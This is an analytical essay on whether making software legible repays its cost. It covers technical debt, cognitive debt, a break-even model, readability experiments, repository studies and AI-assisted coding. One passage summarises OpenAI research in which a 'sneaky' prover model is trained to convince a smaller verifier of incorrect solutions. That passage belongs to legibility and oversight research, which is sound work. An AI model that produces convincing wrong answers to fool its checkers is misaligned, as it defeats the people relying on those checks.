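# Does human legibility pay for itself? The evidence from maintenance, debugging and security

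## What legibility is and when it would pay for itself

The legibility of a software system is how easily a competent person can work out what the system does, why it does it, and what a change to it would do. Programmers keep a system legible by choosing clear names, dividing the code into parts that make sense separately, writing down the reasons for decisions, and refactoring, which means changing the structure of code without changing its behaviour. This work takes time. Legibility can also mean giving up performance, because the fastest or most accurate design is sometimes one that nobody can follow. The legibility tax is the time and performance lost, minus whatever legibility saves.

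Many programmers hold that making a system legible saves more effort over its lifetime than it takes, because people who understand the system can debug, extend and secure it more easily. The question is pressing because language models now write code faster than people can evaluate it. In *Comprehension Debt*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) points out that a junior engineer with such a tool can generate code faster than a senior engineer can audit it, whereas previously the senior could review code faster than the junior could write it.

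### Clean code, understanding, and designs that people can understand

Evidence about legibility often mixes three different things.

Clean code is a property of the text, so people can inspect it and programs can score it without checking whether anyone on the team knows the system.

A team understands a system when some of its members can answer questions about it and predict what a change will do. If those people all leave at once, the team loses that understanding even though the code hasn't changed.

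A design is understandable if a competent person could come to understand it given enough time. A neural network whose decisions depend on millions of learned numbers may fail this test even if the code around it is very tidy.

The costs also come at different times. Clean code takes work mostly while the team is writing it. Understanding takes work again each time somebody leaves and a newcomer has to learn the system. And if the understandable design performs worse than the alternative, the owner bears that loss for as long as the system runs. So an experiment in which people read short, unfamiliar functions and find the tidy ones easier is evidence about clean code, but it provides rather little evidence about what a team loses when its one expert retires.

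### Technical debt

The usual terms for these costs, debt and interest, come from the programmer Ward Cunningham. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote in a 1992 experience report, quoted in Cutter's online profile *Ward Cunningham*. A little debt speeds up development so long as the team repays it promptly with a rewrite. Every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest, and enough of it can bring a whole engineering organization to a standstill.

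Technical debt means design or coding choices that save effort now but make later changes harder. The principal is the effort needed to remove the debt, and the interest is the extra effort the debt adds to work while it remains.

The consultant Martin Fowler (2019), in *Technical Debt*, gives a worked example. A new feature would take four days in a well-organized code base, but the modules are confusing, so it takes six. The two extra days are the interest on the debt, and the five days it would take to clean up the modules are the principal. Cleaning up first would mean spending nine days instead of six if only one feature is built, but seventeen instead of eighteen if there are three similar features. Fowler prefers to clean up gradually, for instance by spending two extra days on the first feature to reduce the interest on later ones to a day each. On his figures, this takes as long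 over three features as not cleaning up at all, but if the later features never come, it loses two days rather than the three lost by a full cleanup.

Unlike interest on money, which accrues with time, interest on technical debt is due only when somebody has to work with the code. Fowler concludes that a team can leave a horrible module alone if nobody needs to modify it, but should be strict about modules that change every week. He also admits that none of the quantities in his example can be measured objectively and that estimates of them are poor, which weakens a metaphor that appeals mainly because it resembles accounting.

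In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, a video transcript, Cunningham says he coined the metaphor to explain the refactoring of a product called WyCash. As his team learned more about the application, they kept modifying the program to look as if they had known what they were doing all along. Debt in this sense is the gap between the program and what its developers have since learned. Even careful programmers accumulate it, so it has less to do with sloppy work than later usage suggests.

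### The program as a theory, and cognitive debt

A program can also be in good order when nobody knows it well enough to change it. The computer scientist Peter Naur gave the classic account of this in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985). He argued that the main product of programming is a theory that the programmers hold, and that program text and documentation are secondary. He took the word "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom a person who has a theory of something can deal with it competently and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say which part of the world each piece of the program corresponds to, and why the piece is the way it is. When asked for a change, this programmer can see which of the program's existing abilities the new demand resembles. Naur thought that nobody could write this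 last skill down, because recognizing a similarity, like recognizing a face or a tune, does not reduce to rules.

His best evidence is a story about a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into machine instructions. Group A had written one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer, so group A gave them the full annotated text, a good deal of written design discussion, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already in the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed those facilities at length. The additions would have wrecked the design. Members of group A saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without guidance from group A. After about ten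 years, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case is a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The programmers who diagnosed its faults had worked on it full time for several years, since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further documentation that would help. Other groups, who operated particular installations and had both documentation and guidance from the producer, regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

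These are two anecdotes, either from Naur's own experience or from people who told him about theirs. In the same paper he complains that advocates of programming methods have no controlled experiments to show, but he has none either. The compiler story is still a good anecdote because Group B was motivated and the documentation was thorough, so neither low motivation nor poor documentation explains the group's difficulties. If the story is typical, a company that spends money on the text alone will save less than expected, because part of the saving comes from working alongside people who already know the system.

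Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory dissolves. The program may keep producing useful results for years, and its death becomes visible only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. He called it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, but a few lines later he said that such a revival is at best costly and may produce a theory that differs from the original. An argument about costs needs only the second, weaker claim, which is also easier to believe.

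Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, took up Naur's idea in a February 2026 essay on cognitive debt. The term, already in use, refers to the gap between what a system does and what its team understands of it, which can exist even when the code is clean. Storey describes a team of students building a product in her entrepreneurship course. By week seven or eight, they could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed technical debt, but when she talked it through with them, no one could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts of the system were supposed to fit together.

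This example calls for some caution because the code may also have been messy, as Storey allows, and one conversation with one team is not enough to separate the two debts. Her view that cognitive debt is likely to be the bigger threat as AI agents spread is a forecast. The distinction still seems sound, and it matters in practice because refactoring the code will not by itself repair a team's understanding. Storey's suggested remedies include requiring at least one person to fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships, and holding regular sessions for the team to rebuild its shared understanding of the system. Both take up working time for as long as the project lasts.

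Osmani, who prefers the name "comprehension debt", adds that managers are likely to miss it because it lacks the signs of technical debt, such as slow builds and tangled dependencies. The code can be tidy, the tests can pass, and the usual measures of speed and output can look excellent while nobody knows how the system works.

### Where the phrase "legibility tax" comes from

The phrase comes from research on language models, where it had a narrower meaning. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write out solutions to grade-school maths problems. When they rewarded it only for correct answers, the model became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and strange. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each solution, became slower and less reliable at telling right solutions from wrong ones.

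The researchers then tried a different kind of training. In each round, a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model, the prover, earned reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After several rounds, the helpful solutions were as easy for the contractors to judge as the starting model's, and much more accurate. They were still less accurate than the solutions of the model trained for correctness alone, and this shortfall is the legibility tax in the original sense.

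Kirchner and colleagues cite Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) for the phrase, but it does not occur there. Leike writes about alignment taxes, the extra burdens of making an AI system do what people intend, and separates them into lost performance, development effort and expense, and delayed deployment. He also notes that a performance tax can be negative, since alignment training has sometimes raised a model's scores.

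In Leike's terms, OpenAI measured only a performance tax. Nobody in the experiment had to maintain anything, so it could not measure any savings. The researchers themselves say the measured tax may be too high, because the same text had to serve both as the model's working and as its explanation to the reader. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose splitting the two jobs. They first train a solver purely for correctness, then a separate "translator" model to put its solution into a form that is easy to check, without changing the answer. To the extent that this works, it replaces a loss of performance with the cost of building and running a second model.

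### The break-even condition

A short inequality brings these costs together. Legibility pays for itself when

T(ns + q − l) > P

Here P is the extra time or money it takes to build the system legibly, and T is the system's lifetime in years. The team makes n changes a year, and legibility saves s on each. q is the expected yearly loss from incidents that legibility prevents, and l is the yearly value of any performance the owner gives up for legibility. P, s, q and l have to be in the same unit, such as person-days or money.

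In Fowler's example of the confusing modules, P is five days, s is two days per feature, and there are three features in total, so the work saves six days and takes five. In Leike's categories, P is a development tax and l is a performance tax. Delay has no separate symbol, but a company that loses sales by launching late can add the loss to P.

In a hypothetical system, P = 20 person-days, n = 10, s = 1, q = 10 and l = 0. Legibility saves ten days a year on changes and ten on incidents, so it breaks even after one year. If the system is a script that its owner retires after three months, legibility saves only 5 of the 20 days it took. If the legible design performs worse, and the loss is equivalent to l = 25 person-days a year, legibility loses a net five days a year and never breaks even, however long the system runs.

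The value of q deserves some suspicion because very different benefits can have the same average. Ten days a year could mean that the team avoids one small outage each year, or that legibility lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that would take up 1,000 person-days by one percentage point. In the second case, most teams would work for decades without seeing the benefit, and no one could measure it from their records.

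Discounting changes the result because the team pays P at the start, while the savings arrive later and are worth less today. With a yearly discount rate r, and savings that arrive evenly through the year, the factor T in the condition becomes (1 − (1 + r)^(−T)) / ln(1 + r). For the invented system, with different values of l, this gives:

| Yearly performance loss l | Yearly net saving ns + q − l | Break-even without discounting | Break-even at r = 10% |
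|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 1 year | just over 1 year |
| 10 | 10 | 2 years | 2.2 years |
| 15 | 5 | 4 years | 5 years |
| 18 | 2 | 10 years | 32 years |
| 19 | 1 | 20 years | never |
| 25 | −5 | never | never |

The more slowly legibility pays back, the more discounting affects whether it is worth the investment. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, even savings that continue forever are worth only about ten and a half times the yearly amount, so an investment with a simple payback period longer than ten and a half years never recovers its cost. A constant yearly chance that the owner will scrap the system works like an addition to the discount rate. This is one reason why a start-up that may not exist next year can sensibly write messier code than a bank.

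The condition also favours legibility by treating P as a single payment. Real teams pay every year for refactoring and for teaching newcomers, and this upkeep is subtracted from the bracket just as l is. If Naur and Storey are right about where the understanding resides, upkeep could be a large part of the total cost.

Most studies of software maintenance provide evidence about s and q, but few have measured l. Researchers typically compare messier and cleaner code that does more or less the same job, which sets l to roughly zero. This is reasonable for ordinary business software, where a clear module structure seldom makes the product worse for its users. But it leaves open whether legibility is worthwhile when the illegible design performs better, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. In such cases, even a very large measured s might not be enough.

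### The design stamina hypothesis

Fowler is the best-known advocate of the view that legibility saves more effort than it takes, and he thinks it breaks even early. He distinguishes external quality, such as a pleasant interface, which users can perceive, from internal quality, the good structure of the code, which they cannot. In *Tradable Quality Hypothesis*, Fowler (2011) names the common assumption that a team in a hurry can save time by accepting less of either kind, and rejects it for internal quality. If good structure slowed a team down and did nothing for the user, he says, there would be no reason to bother with it.

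Fowler's alternative is the design stamina hypothesis, which holds that attention to design allows a team to keep up its speed. Fowler (2019), in *Is High Quality Software Worth the Cost?*, illustrates it with two curves of cumulative functionality against time. The team that neglects internal quality starts faster but then slows down, because each new feature requires people to understand a growing tangle of code and causes unexpected breakages. The careful team starts slower but holds its pace, so the curves eventually cross. Quality and speed trade off only until that point, after which the careful team stays ahead, and Fowler concludes that the "cost" of high internal quality is negative.

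Fowler says the curves cross within weeks. He admits that he located the crossing by asking skilled developers he knows, and he calls the drawing a "pseudo-graph" because nobody can measure the functionality that a team delivers. In the invented system, recovering 20 person-days in four weeks would mean saving one person's entire working time for that month. This is believable for a team of ten, which would need a productivity gain of about a tenth, but not for a single programmer, who would have to save all of their working time.

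Skilled developers' opinions have some value because they do the work, but they also take pride in good design, and few will have built the same product twice to compare. James Shore, in *AoAD2 Chapter*, from his handbook on agile development, says he knows of no good studies on whether continuous attention to design steadily reduces the time changes take, and offers his own records instead. In a programming screencast, he added networking to a drawing application one piece at a time. Sharing the user's mouse pointer took 12 hours, line-drawing 6.5, and clearing the screen 2.75. The decline fits the hypothesis, but it would also be expected if the first piece included most of the groundwork and clearing a screen is easier than drawing on it. Fowler's essay had offered only opinions until 2024, when he added a note pointing to newer measurements from company code bases.

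Fowler also openly assumes that l is zero. He imagines two flight-delay applications that are identical to the user, one with neat code and one with tangled code, and asks which will be ahead in a few months. It is very plausibly the neat one. The example does not cover a choice between a neat application and a tangled one that predicts delays better.

### If code becomes disposable

A newer objection concerns T and n. A coding agent is a language model that reads, edits and runs code over many steps with little supervision. If an agent can regenerate a module from a description in an hour, the team can throw the old version away instead of changing it. The code then lasts weeks instead of years, the number of changes to it drops to nearly zero, and the work that went into making it legible is lost.

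Naur would have agreed with part of this. He recommended that a new team discard the text of a dead program and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more and possibly less than reviving it. He reasoned that fitting a new theory to somebody else's text is slow and frustrating, while a team that writes its own program acquires the theory along the way. But when an agent rewrites the program, no person acquires the theory, so the cognitive debt is as large as before.

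The plan also requires a description good enough to regenerate the code from, and Osmani doubts that teams will have one. Turning a specification into code involves many small decisions about unusual cases, error handling and data structures, so two engineers who follow the same specification produce programs that behave differently, and users come to rely on some of the differences. Writing a specification detailed enough to prevent this would more or less mean writing the program again in a language that machines can't run. Tests help, but people don't write them for behaviour they never thought about, such as Osmani's example of an item that turns completely transparent when the user drags it.

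The three-month script still fails the condition, so legibility is not worthwhile there. The objection is probably right about prototypes, one-off analyses and other code that nothing else depends on. It is weaker for a system that holds years of customer data or that other systems call, because the system's behaviour has to survive each rewrite. q also does not shrink just because the code is new, since someone still has to work out why, for example, payments have stopped.

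Cheap code generation also lowers P. An agent that can rewrite a module in an hour can presumably tidy it in an hour too, so both sides of the inequality fall, and the objection holds only if the savings fall faster than the cost. That depends partly on whether agents work better on clean code than on messy code, which experiments can test.

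## Experiments on how code readability affects programmers

The most direct way to measure s, the effort that legibility saves on each change, is to time programmers doing the same job on clean code and on messy code. These experiments find clear effects when the code is only a few lines long, but the effects are much harder to find when professionals maintain whole systems.

### Names

Hofmeister and colleagues measured how long professional C# developers took to find a defect in short pieces of code. The identifiers, which are the names programmers choose for variables, functions and other parts of a program, were full words, abbreviations or single letters. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) recounts that the researchers recruited the developers through social networks and industry conferences and ran the experiment online. The developers worked 19 per cent faster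 when the identifiers were full words, according to the summary in *Understanding Digits in Identifier Names* (2022).

Working 19 per cent faster means taking about 16 per cent less time. If a programmer spends one day of a two-day change reading code, full-word names would save 0.16 days per change, or 1.6 days over ten changes a year, compared with the ten days assumed for the invented system in the previous section. That isn't much, but a good name takes only seconds to choose, so names may be the easiest case in which legibility saves more time than it takes.

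Studies disagree on whether full names help programmers more than abbreviations. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) cites several in which abbreviations made no significant difference, and one in which full names did not help novices find and fix faults. The disagreement may partly depend on which abbreviations the researchers picked, since programmers probably read "max" as easily as "maximum". The same paper cites evidence that misleading names can be worse than consecutive letters of the alphabet, because they lead readers into errors. Programmers therefore need to rename a function when its behaviour changes, or the old name may do more harm than "x" would.

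### Atoms of confusion

Gopstein and colleagues studied very small patterns in C and C++ that programmers tend to misread, which they called atoms of confusion. The code is valid and the computer runs it without any ambiguity, but people get it wrong. Here is an example, similar to one in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024):

```
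r = 1;
if (a > 0)
    if (b > 0)
        r = 2;
else
    r = 3;
```

If a is −1, the indentation suggests that r ends up as 3. But C and Java ignore indentation and attach an "else" to the nearest "if", which here is the inner one. The program therefore skips both the inner "if" and its "else", and r stays at 1. Correct indentation would remove this source of confusion without affecting performance.

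Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the work of Gopstein's team with 132 computer science students. For 7 of the 14 patterns tested, the students were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely to make a mistake than on equivalent clean code. Ratios can be this large because almost nobody misreads the clean version. The students were also novices, and researchers choose these patterns because they suspect them of misleading people, so the results describe the worst lines in a program rather than average ones.

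Experienced programmers often leave confusing code alone. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) cites a survey in which most programmers recognized certain patterns as confusing but were often reluctant to rewrite working code. Martin Fowler would accept this in code that nobody needs to modify.

### Spaghetti code

In *A Large Scale Empirical Study of the Impact of Spaghetti Code* (2020), Politowski and colleagues tested how well people understood Java code with two larger structural problems, blobs and spaghetti code. A blob is a class that does too many jobs. A class is a unit of code that bundles data with the functions that use it. Spaghetti code has long, tangled functions. The three experiments had 24, 30 and 79 participants at two Canadian universities and one Italian one.

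One blob or case of spaghetti code had little effect. With two of either, the participants took significantly longer, gave fewer correct answers and had to put in more effort. If this holds generally, s depends on how the problems cluster, and a team would do better to clean up the worst areas than to remove every isolated flaw.

### Professionals maintaining four versions of one system

*Quantifying the Effect of Code Smells on Maintenance Effort* (Sjøberg, Yamashita and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that came much closer to ordinary maintenance. Four companies had each built a web-based information system from the same requirements, for between €18,000 and €61,000. The four versions ran side by side for two years, until platform changes meant that all of them needed work. The researchers hired six professional developers to do it. Two of the tasks got the systems running again,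 and the third added a kind of report that users had asked for.

Each developer did all three tasks on one system and then repeated them on another. The work took three to four weeks, and the developers modified 298 of the 379 Java files. A plug-in for their programming tool recorded how long they spent on each file. Before the work began, the researchers used two other tools to count 12 kinds of code smell, which are patterns that people think make code harder to understand or change. One was the god class, which is nearly the same as a blob. Another was feature envy, where a function uses data from another class more than data from its own.

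Sjøberg and colleagues then used regression, a statistical method that estimates what each factor contributes while holding the others fixed. They added factors in stages:

| Factors in the model | Share of variation in time explained (adjusted R²) | Smells linked to more time |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, system, first or second round | 0.15 | not included |
| The above and 12 smells | 0.36 | feature envy, god class, and three others weakly |
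| The above and file size | 0.42 | feature envy, weakly |
| The above and number of changes | 0.58 | none |

Without the 12 smells, the last model still explained 0.58 of the variation. When file size replaced the smells, it explained 0.38, slightly more than all 12 smells together. One smell, a class that does not need what it inherits from a more general class, was even associated with less time. This may well be chance, since its p-value of 0.009 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing 12 smells at once.

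The totals for whole systems also suggest that size affects how long the work takes. After an adjustment for practice, the largest system took 39 hours and the smallest 17, even though the largest had the fewest smells per thousand lines of Java. Two of the systems had about the same amount of code, but the one with files half as long took 28 hours and the other took 17, which does not fit the usual advice to split code into small files. I would not put much weight on these comparisons, however, because only two or three developers completed the work on each system, and one developer could take almost twice as long as another on the same system.

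Practice also made a large difference. The developers needed about 40 per cent less time in the second round, when the code was again new to them but they already knew the tasks and what the system was for. This fits Naur's view that much of a programmer's effectiveness comes from knowledge of the problem, which smell detectors cannot measure.

### Whether to adjust for size

The result depends heavily on the adjustments. Sjøberg and colleagues had a good reason to adjust for file size, because a longer file has room for more smells and takes longer to work on, whether or not the smells do any harm. Size could therefore be a confounder, a common cause that makes smells and working time look connected even if neither affects the other. Files with at least one smell were on average twice as long as files with none.

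But bad structure can also make a file long. Suppose a 400-line file contains the same 200 lines of logic twice, and a change to it takes two hours instead of one. A regression that holds size fixed compares this file with other 400-line files, which also take two hours, so the duplication appears harmless even though removing it would save an hour. Size here is a mediator, a step between cause and effect, and adjusting for it hides the harm the researchers want to measure. The adjustment is correct if the file is long because it does twice as much, but researchers can't tell from the regression which case they have.

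The adjustment for the number of changes is harder to defend. Sjøberg and colleagues used that number as a sign of the quality of the developers' work, and they note that a developer whose first approach fails may have to start again. Confusing code could plausibly cause that failure, so the adjustment could remove another part of the harm from the estimate.

The true effect of the smells therefore probably lies between the unadjusted and fully adjusted estimates. *Code Smell Severity in Predictive Modeling*, a later review of 38 studies, finds that the independent effect of smells on directly measured effort remains inconsistent once researchers consider confounders. This weakens the case for using smell counts to decide what to refactor. It affects the broader case for legibility less, because size mattered a great deal and shorter programs are usually easier to understand.

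### Code written with AI help

If programmers accept code from an AI assistant without much thought, the next person might find it harder to work on. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 151 participants, 95 per cent of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application with or without an AI assistant. In the second phase, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

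The median time was 136 minutes for code written with AI help and 173 minutes for code written without it, but the times varied so much that the difference was not significant (p = 0.56). Quality was about the same. The average CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that the company CodeScene computes from code smells, was 8.49 with AI help and 8.44 without. Borg works for CodeScene, but the result for time does not depend on CodeHealth.

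This is weak evidence that there is no difference. Borg and colleagues calculated that they needed 128 people in the second phase for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but they had 75, which lowered the chance to about 57 per cent. Their 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower, so AI help could still slow the next developer down by a fifth. The experiment also doesn't test whether clean code is worth having, because the solutions from the first phase had similar CodeHealth whether or not developers had used AI.

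Most of the data are from late 2024, before coding agents were common, and no participant in the first phase handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. Still, four of the AI users added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody without AI added more than 660. The two who added the most also got the highest CodeHealth scores. Much of the largest submission was comments, tests and a library, which may do little harm. But if code size is what increases maintenance effort, as Sjøberg and colleagues found, a score based on code smells could improve while the code becomes harder to maintain.

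Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the experiment could not detect a loss of understanding among the original programmers. Shen and Tamkin (2026) looked for such a loss in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done for the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 developers who were new to Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it. Half had a chat assistant, built on the model GPT-4o, that could produce complete solutions. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

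According to Anthropic's summary, the developers with AI scored 50 per cent on average and those without it scored 67 per cent. Anthropic sells AI assistants, so it had no commercial reason to want this result. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01) and was largest on questions about debugging. The AI users finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference was not statistically significant.

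How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had one. Four participants who delegated everything took 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Two others, who generated the code and then asked questions about it, took 24 minutes, only four and a half minutes longer, and scored 86 per cent. The comparison cannot show that asking questions caused the better scores, because the groups were so small and participants chose their own approach.

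Participants took the quiz, which covered the concepts behind Trio, right after the task. Having them change their own programs a month later would have been a better test of cognitive debt. A developer can look up the details of a library, but the reasons for a team's design decisions may not be written down anywhere.

### From a short task to a system's lifetime

In most of these experiments, people work with unfamiliar code for minutes or hours. This is a reasonable model of a newcomer's first days, or of an engineer repairing another team's system at short notice, but a poor model of somebody who has worked on the same module for five years and knows what the variables hold without relying on their names. Clear names probably save that person less than 16 per cent of reading time.

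Other savings may grow with time. Sjøberg and colleagues note that their developers were making the first major changes since the systems went into operation, so the code had not yet had time to decay. They add that the harm from code smells may appear only after several rounds of maintenance. Familiarity can shrink the saving over time and decay can increase it, so multiplying the result of a short experiment by the number of changes does not give the lifetime saving.

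Short experiments also don't measure two other terms of the break-even condition. In the studies of names and atoms of confusion, the researchers supplied the clean version of the code, so the participants' times don't include P, the cost of producing it. An afternoon is also too short to measure q, the losses from rare incidents that legibility might prevent.

A longer experiment would be expensive. Sjøberg and colleagues paid their six developers a total of about €50,000 for three to four weeks. At that rate, employing them for five years would cost more than €3 million, and six people would still be a small sample.

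## Code quality, defects and development time in real repositories

Few researchers could pay programmers to maintain a system for five years, but software companies already keep records of such work. A version-control system stores every commit, which is a set of file changes that a programmer saves with a short message. An issue tracker, such as Jira, stores bug reports and feature requests, and records when somebody started and finished work on each. Programmers often put the issue's number in the commit message, so researchers can work out which files each issue involved and whether issues took longer in badly written files. The weakness of this method is that nobody assigned the good and bad code at random.

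### Linking files to working time

Tornhill and Borg (2022), in *Code Red*, studied 39 proprietary codebases with 30,737 files in 14 programming languages. The codebases belonged to customers of CodeScene, where Tornhill works, and the records covered six to twelve months of work on each. The researchers sorted the files by CodeHealth score into healthy (8 or above), warning (between 4 and 8) and alert (below 4). CodeScene's staff had chosen these cut-offs using a library of hand-scored examples.

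Tornhill and Borg counted the Jira bug reports for each file. Jira records how long an issue took but not how long each file took, so they used commits to assign development time to each file. Suppose a programmer marks an issue as "in progress" at nine on Monday, commits a change to file A at nine on Tuesday, and commits changes to files A and B at nine on Thursday. File A gets 24 hours for Tuesday's commit and 48 for Thursday's, and file B gets 48. These figures include nights, meetings and other work, so they measure elapsed time rather than effort.

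Converted from minutes to days, the averages were:

| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of files | 27,352 | 3,035 | 350 |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |
| Time per issue | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |
| Longest issue in each file | 10.5 days | 23.6 days | 90.2 days |

Alert files had 15 times as many defects as healthy files. Issues in alert files took 124 per cent longer to resolve, and the longest took about nine times as long as the longest in healthy files.

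The 350 alert files were only about 1 per cent of the total, though. On these averages, they contained about 12 per cent of all the defects, while the healthy files contained 62 per cent. Even if bad code caused the entire difference, raising every file to the healthy level would remove only about 30 per cent of the defects. Over a third of that reduction would come from the alert files, which favours Fowler's advice to clean up code selectively.

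### Why these differences may be too large

Part of the ninefold difference probably comes from how the researchers calculated it. A file with more issues has more chances of a very slow one. If every issue had a 10 per cent chance of taking three months, regardless of code quality, a file with ten issues would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one such delay. Alert files had far more defects, so their longest issues would tend to be longer even if the code didn't slow developers down.

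The 124 per cent figure is an average, so it avoids this problem, but it depends on how the researchers assigned time to files. Every file in a commit gets the full time, even if the programmer spent two days on one file and ten minutes on another. If alert files tend to be central files that many large changes touch, their recorded times include work that programmers did on other files. The paper's test statistic also implies that the three categories account for less than 5 per cent of the variation in development time between files. This is partly because there are so few alert files, but the low share still makes the category a poor guide to how long any particular issue will take.

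CodeScene also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the tool that computes CodeHealth. Tornhill and Borg published their anonymized data, so others can check the calculations. But they kept the criteria for selecting the projects confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the 39 codebases are typical even of CodeScene's customers.

A more basic problem is that hard tasks can produce both bad code and defects. A module that calculates taxes for twenty countries has to deal with hundreds of special cases. Even if its programmers write good code, it will probably be tangled, they will make mistakes, and each change will take a while. Defects could also cause bad code, since a series of rushed bug fixes can ruin code that started out clean. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge this and suggest randomized trials as one way to settle it.

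### Size and coupling

Because *Code Red* counts defects per file rather than per line, alert files may have more defects simply because they contain more code. Tornhill and Borg checked whether size could explain development time, and found that development time correlated only weakly with the number of added lines (0.13) and more strongly with CodeHealth (−0.58). But they did not run this check for defects, or put size and CodeHealth into one model.

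An older study suggests that this matters a great deal. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) used ten measures of structure to compare classes in a large C++ telecommunications framework. Some classes had faults that had caused failures in the field, and the others had no such faults. One of the measures was coupling, the number of other classes a class depends on or that depend on it.

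In the telecommunications framework, the ten measures at first predicted faults about as well as in earlier studies, but none of them did after El Emam and colleagues adjusted for class size. There had been good reason to expect coupling to cause faults, because a programmer who changes a tightly coupled class also has to understand the classes it is connected to. El Emam and colleagues describe an experiment in which people modified equivalent Java programs, and the time they took correlated strongly with the number of functions they had to trace.

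Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objected that a confounder has to come before the variable it confounds, and that size does not come before measures such as coupling. This is a fair objection to calling size a confounder, but the job a class has to do comes before both size and coupling. A class that handles payments, refunds and currency conversion will be long and will depend on many other classes, and its size roughly indicates how difficult that job is. Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that Zhou and colleagues (2014) also found that size confounded most such measures and recommended controlling for it.

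Adjusting for size can hide harm, as the earlier example of duplicated logic showed, so El Emam's result does not prove that coupling is harmless. Still, if defects depend mainly on the amount of code, a team will remove defects by deleting 1,000 lines of duplicated logic, but not by splitting a 3,000-line file into ten files of 300 lines.

The results also depend on which flaws researchers count. SonarQube, a widely used static analysis tool, checks code against a long list of rules and estimates how long each violation would take to fix. Tornhill and Borg cite Lenarduzzi and colleagues (2021), who found no evidence that these violations made Jira issues take longer to resolve. *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults and Changes* (2019) reports a detectable but small effect.

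These findings are compatible with *Code Red*. Lenarduzzi and colleagues measured lead time, which includes the wait before anybody starts work, and a wait of several weeks could easily hide a delay of a day or two. Many rule violations are also trivial, while CodeHealth includes larger problems such as god classes. But CodeHealth might also do better because it is good at finding large, central files, and then its advantage would be weaker evidence about legibility.

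### Following the same engineers at Google

Comparing people with their earlier selves removes some of these confounders. Google surveys the same engineers every nine months. In *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?*, Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) used the answers of 2,139 engineers who had responded twice to test whether those who became more satisfied with their project's code also came to feel more productive. Anything that stays constant for a person, such as education or a habit of giving high scores, cannot explain a change between the surveys.

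Of the 39 factors in the analysis, satisfaction with the project's code quality had the largest effect relative to how much it normally varied. Moving from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" was associated with a 10.5 per cent rise in self-rated productivity. This rise is much smaller than the differences in *Code Red*, although the two studies measured different things.

An engineer having a good year might rate everything higher, so Cheng and colleagues ran a second analysis using work logs from 3,389 engineers. The same improvement in satisfaction preceded a 10 per cent fall in the median time spent actively coding each change and a 22 per cent fall in the time between submitting a change and deploying it. They found no evidence that higher productivity led to better code, and concluded that code quality affects productivity.

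The timing supports this conclusion less well than it first appears. The researchers measured the change in satisfaction from the third quarter of 2018 to the second quarter of 2019, and the change in working time from the same starting quarter to the third quarter of 2019, so the two periods mostly overlap. For the test of the opposite direction, the paper gives dates that put the end of the productivity period one quarter after the end of the quality period. Unless this is a misprint, the test could hardly have shown that productivity came first.

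An engineer who moved to a better-run project would also have reported better code and finished work sooner. The large fall in deployment time is some evidence of this, because deployment happens after the code is written and its speed depends more on the project's tests and release process than on whether people can read the code.

Google's engineers often name poor or missing documentation as one of their three main hindrances, but changes in their ratings of documentation had no significant relationship with productivity. This is consistent with Naur's view that documents convey little of what a programmer needs to know. Documentation at Google may also have changed too little between surveys to have a measurable effect.

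### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

The study closest to a causal estimate is *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026), which examines projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI coding agent. The researchers searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects containing Cursor's configuration files and used the date of the first such file as the adoption date. They found 806 projects with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but had the same main programming language and a similar history of activity.

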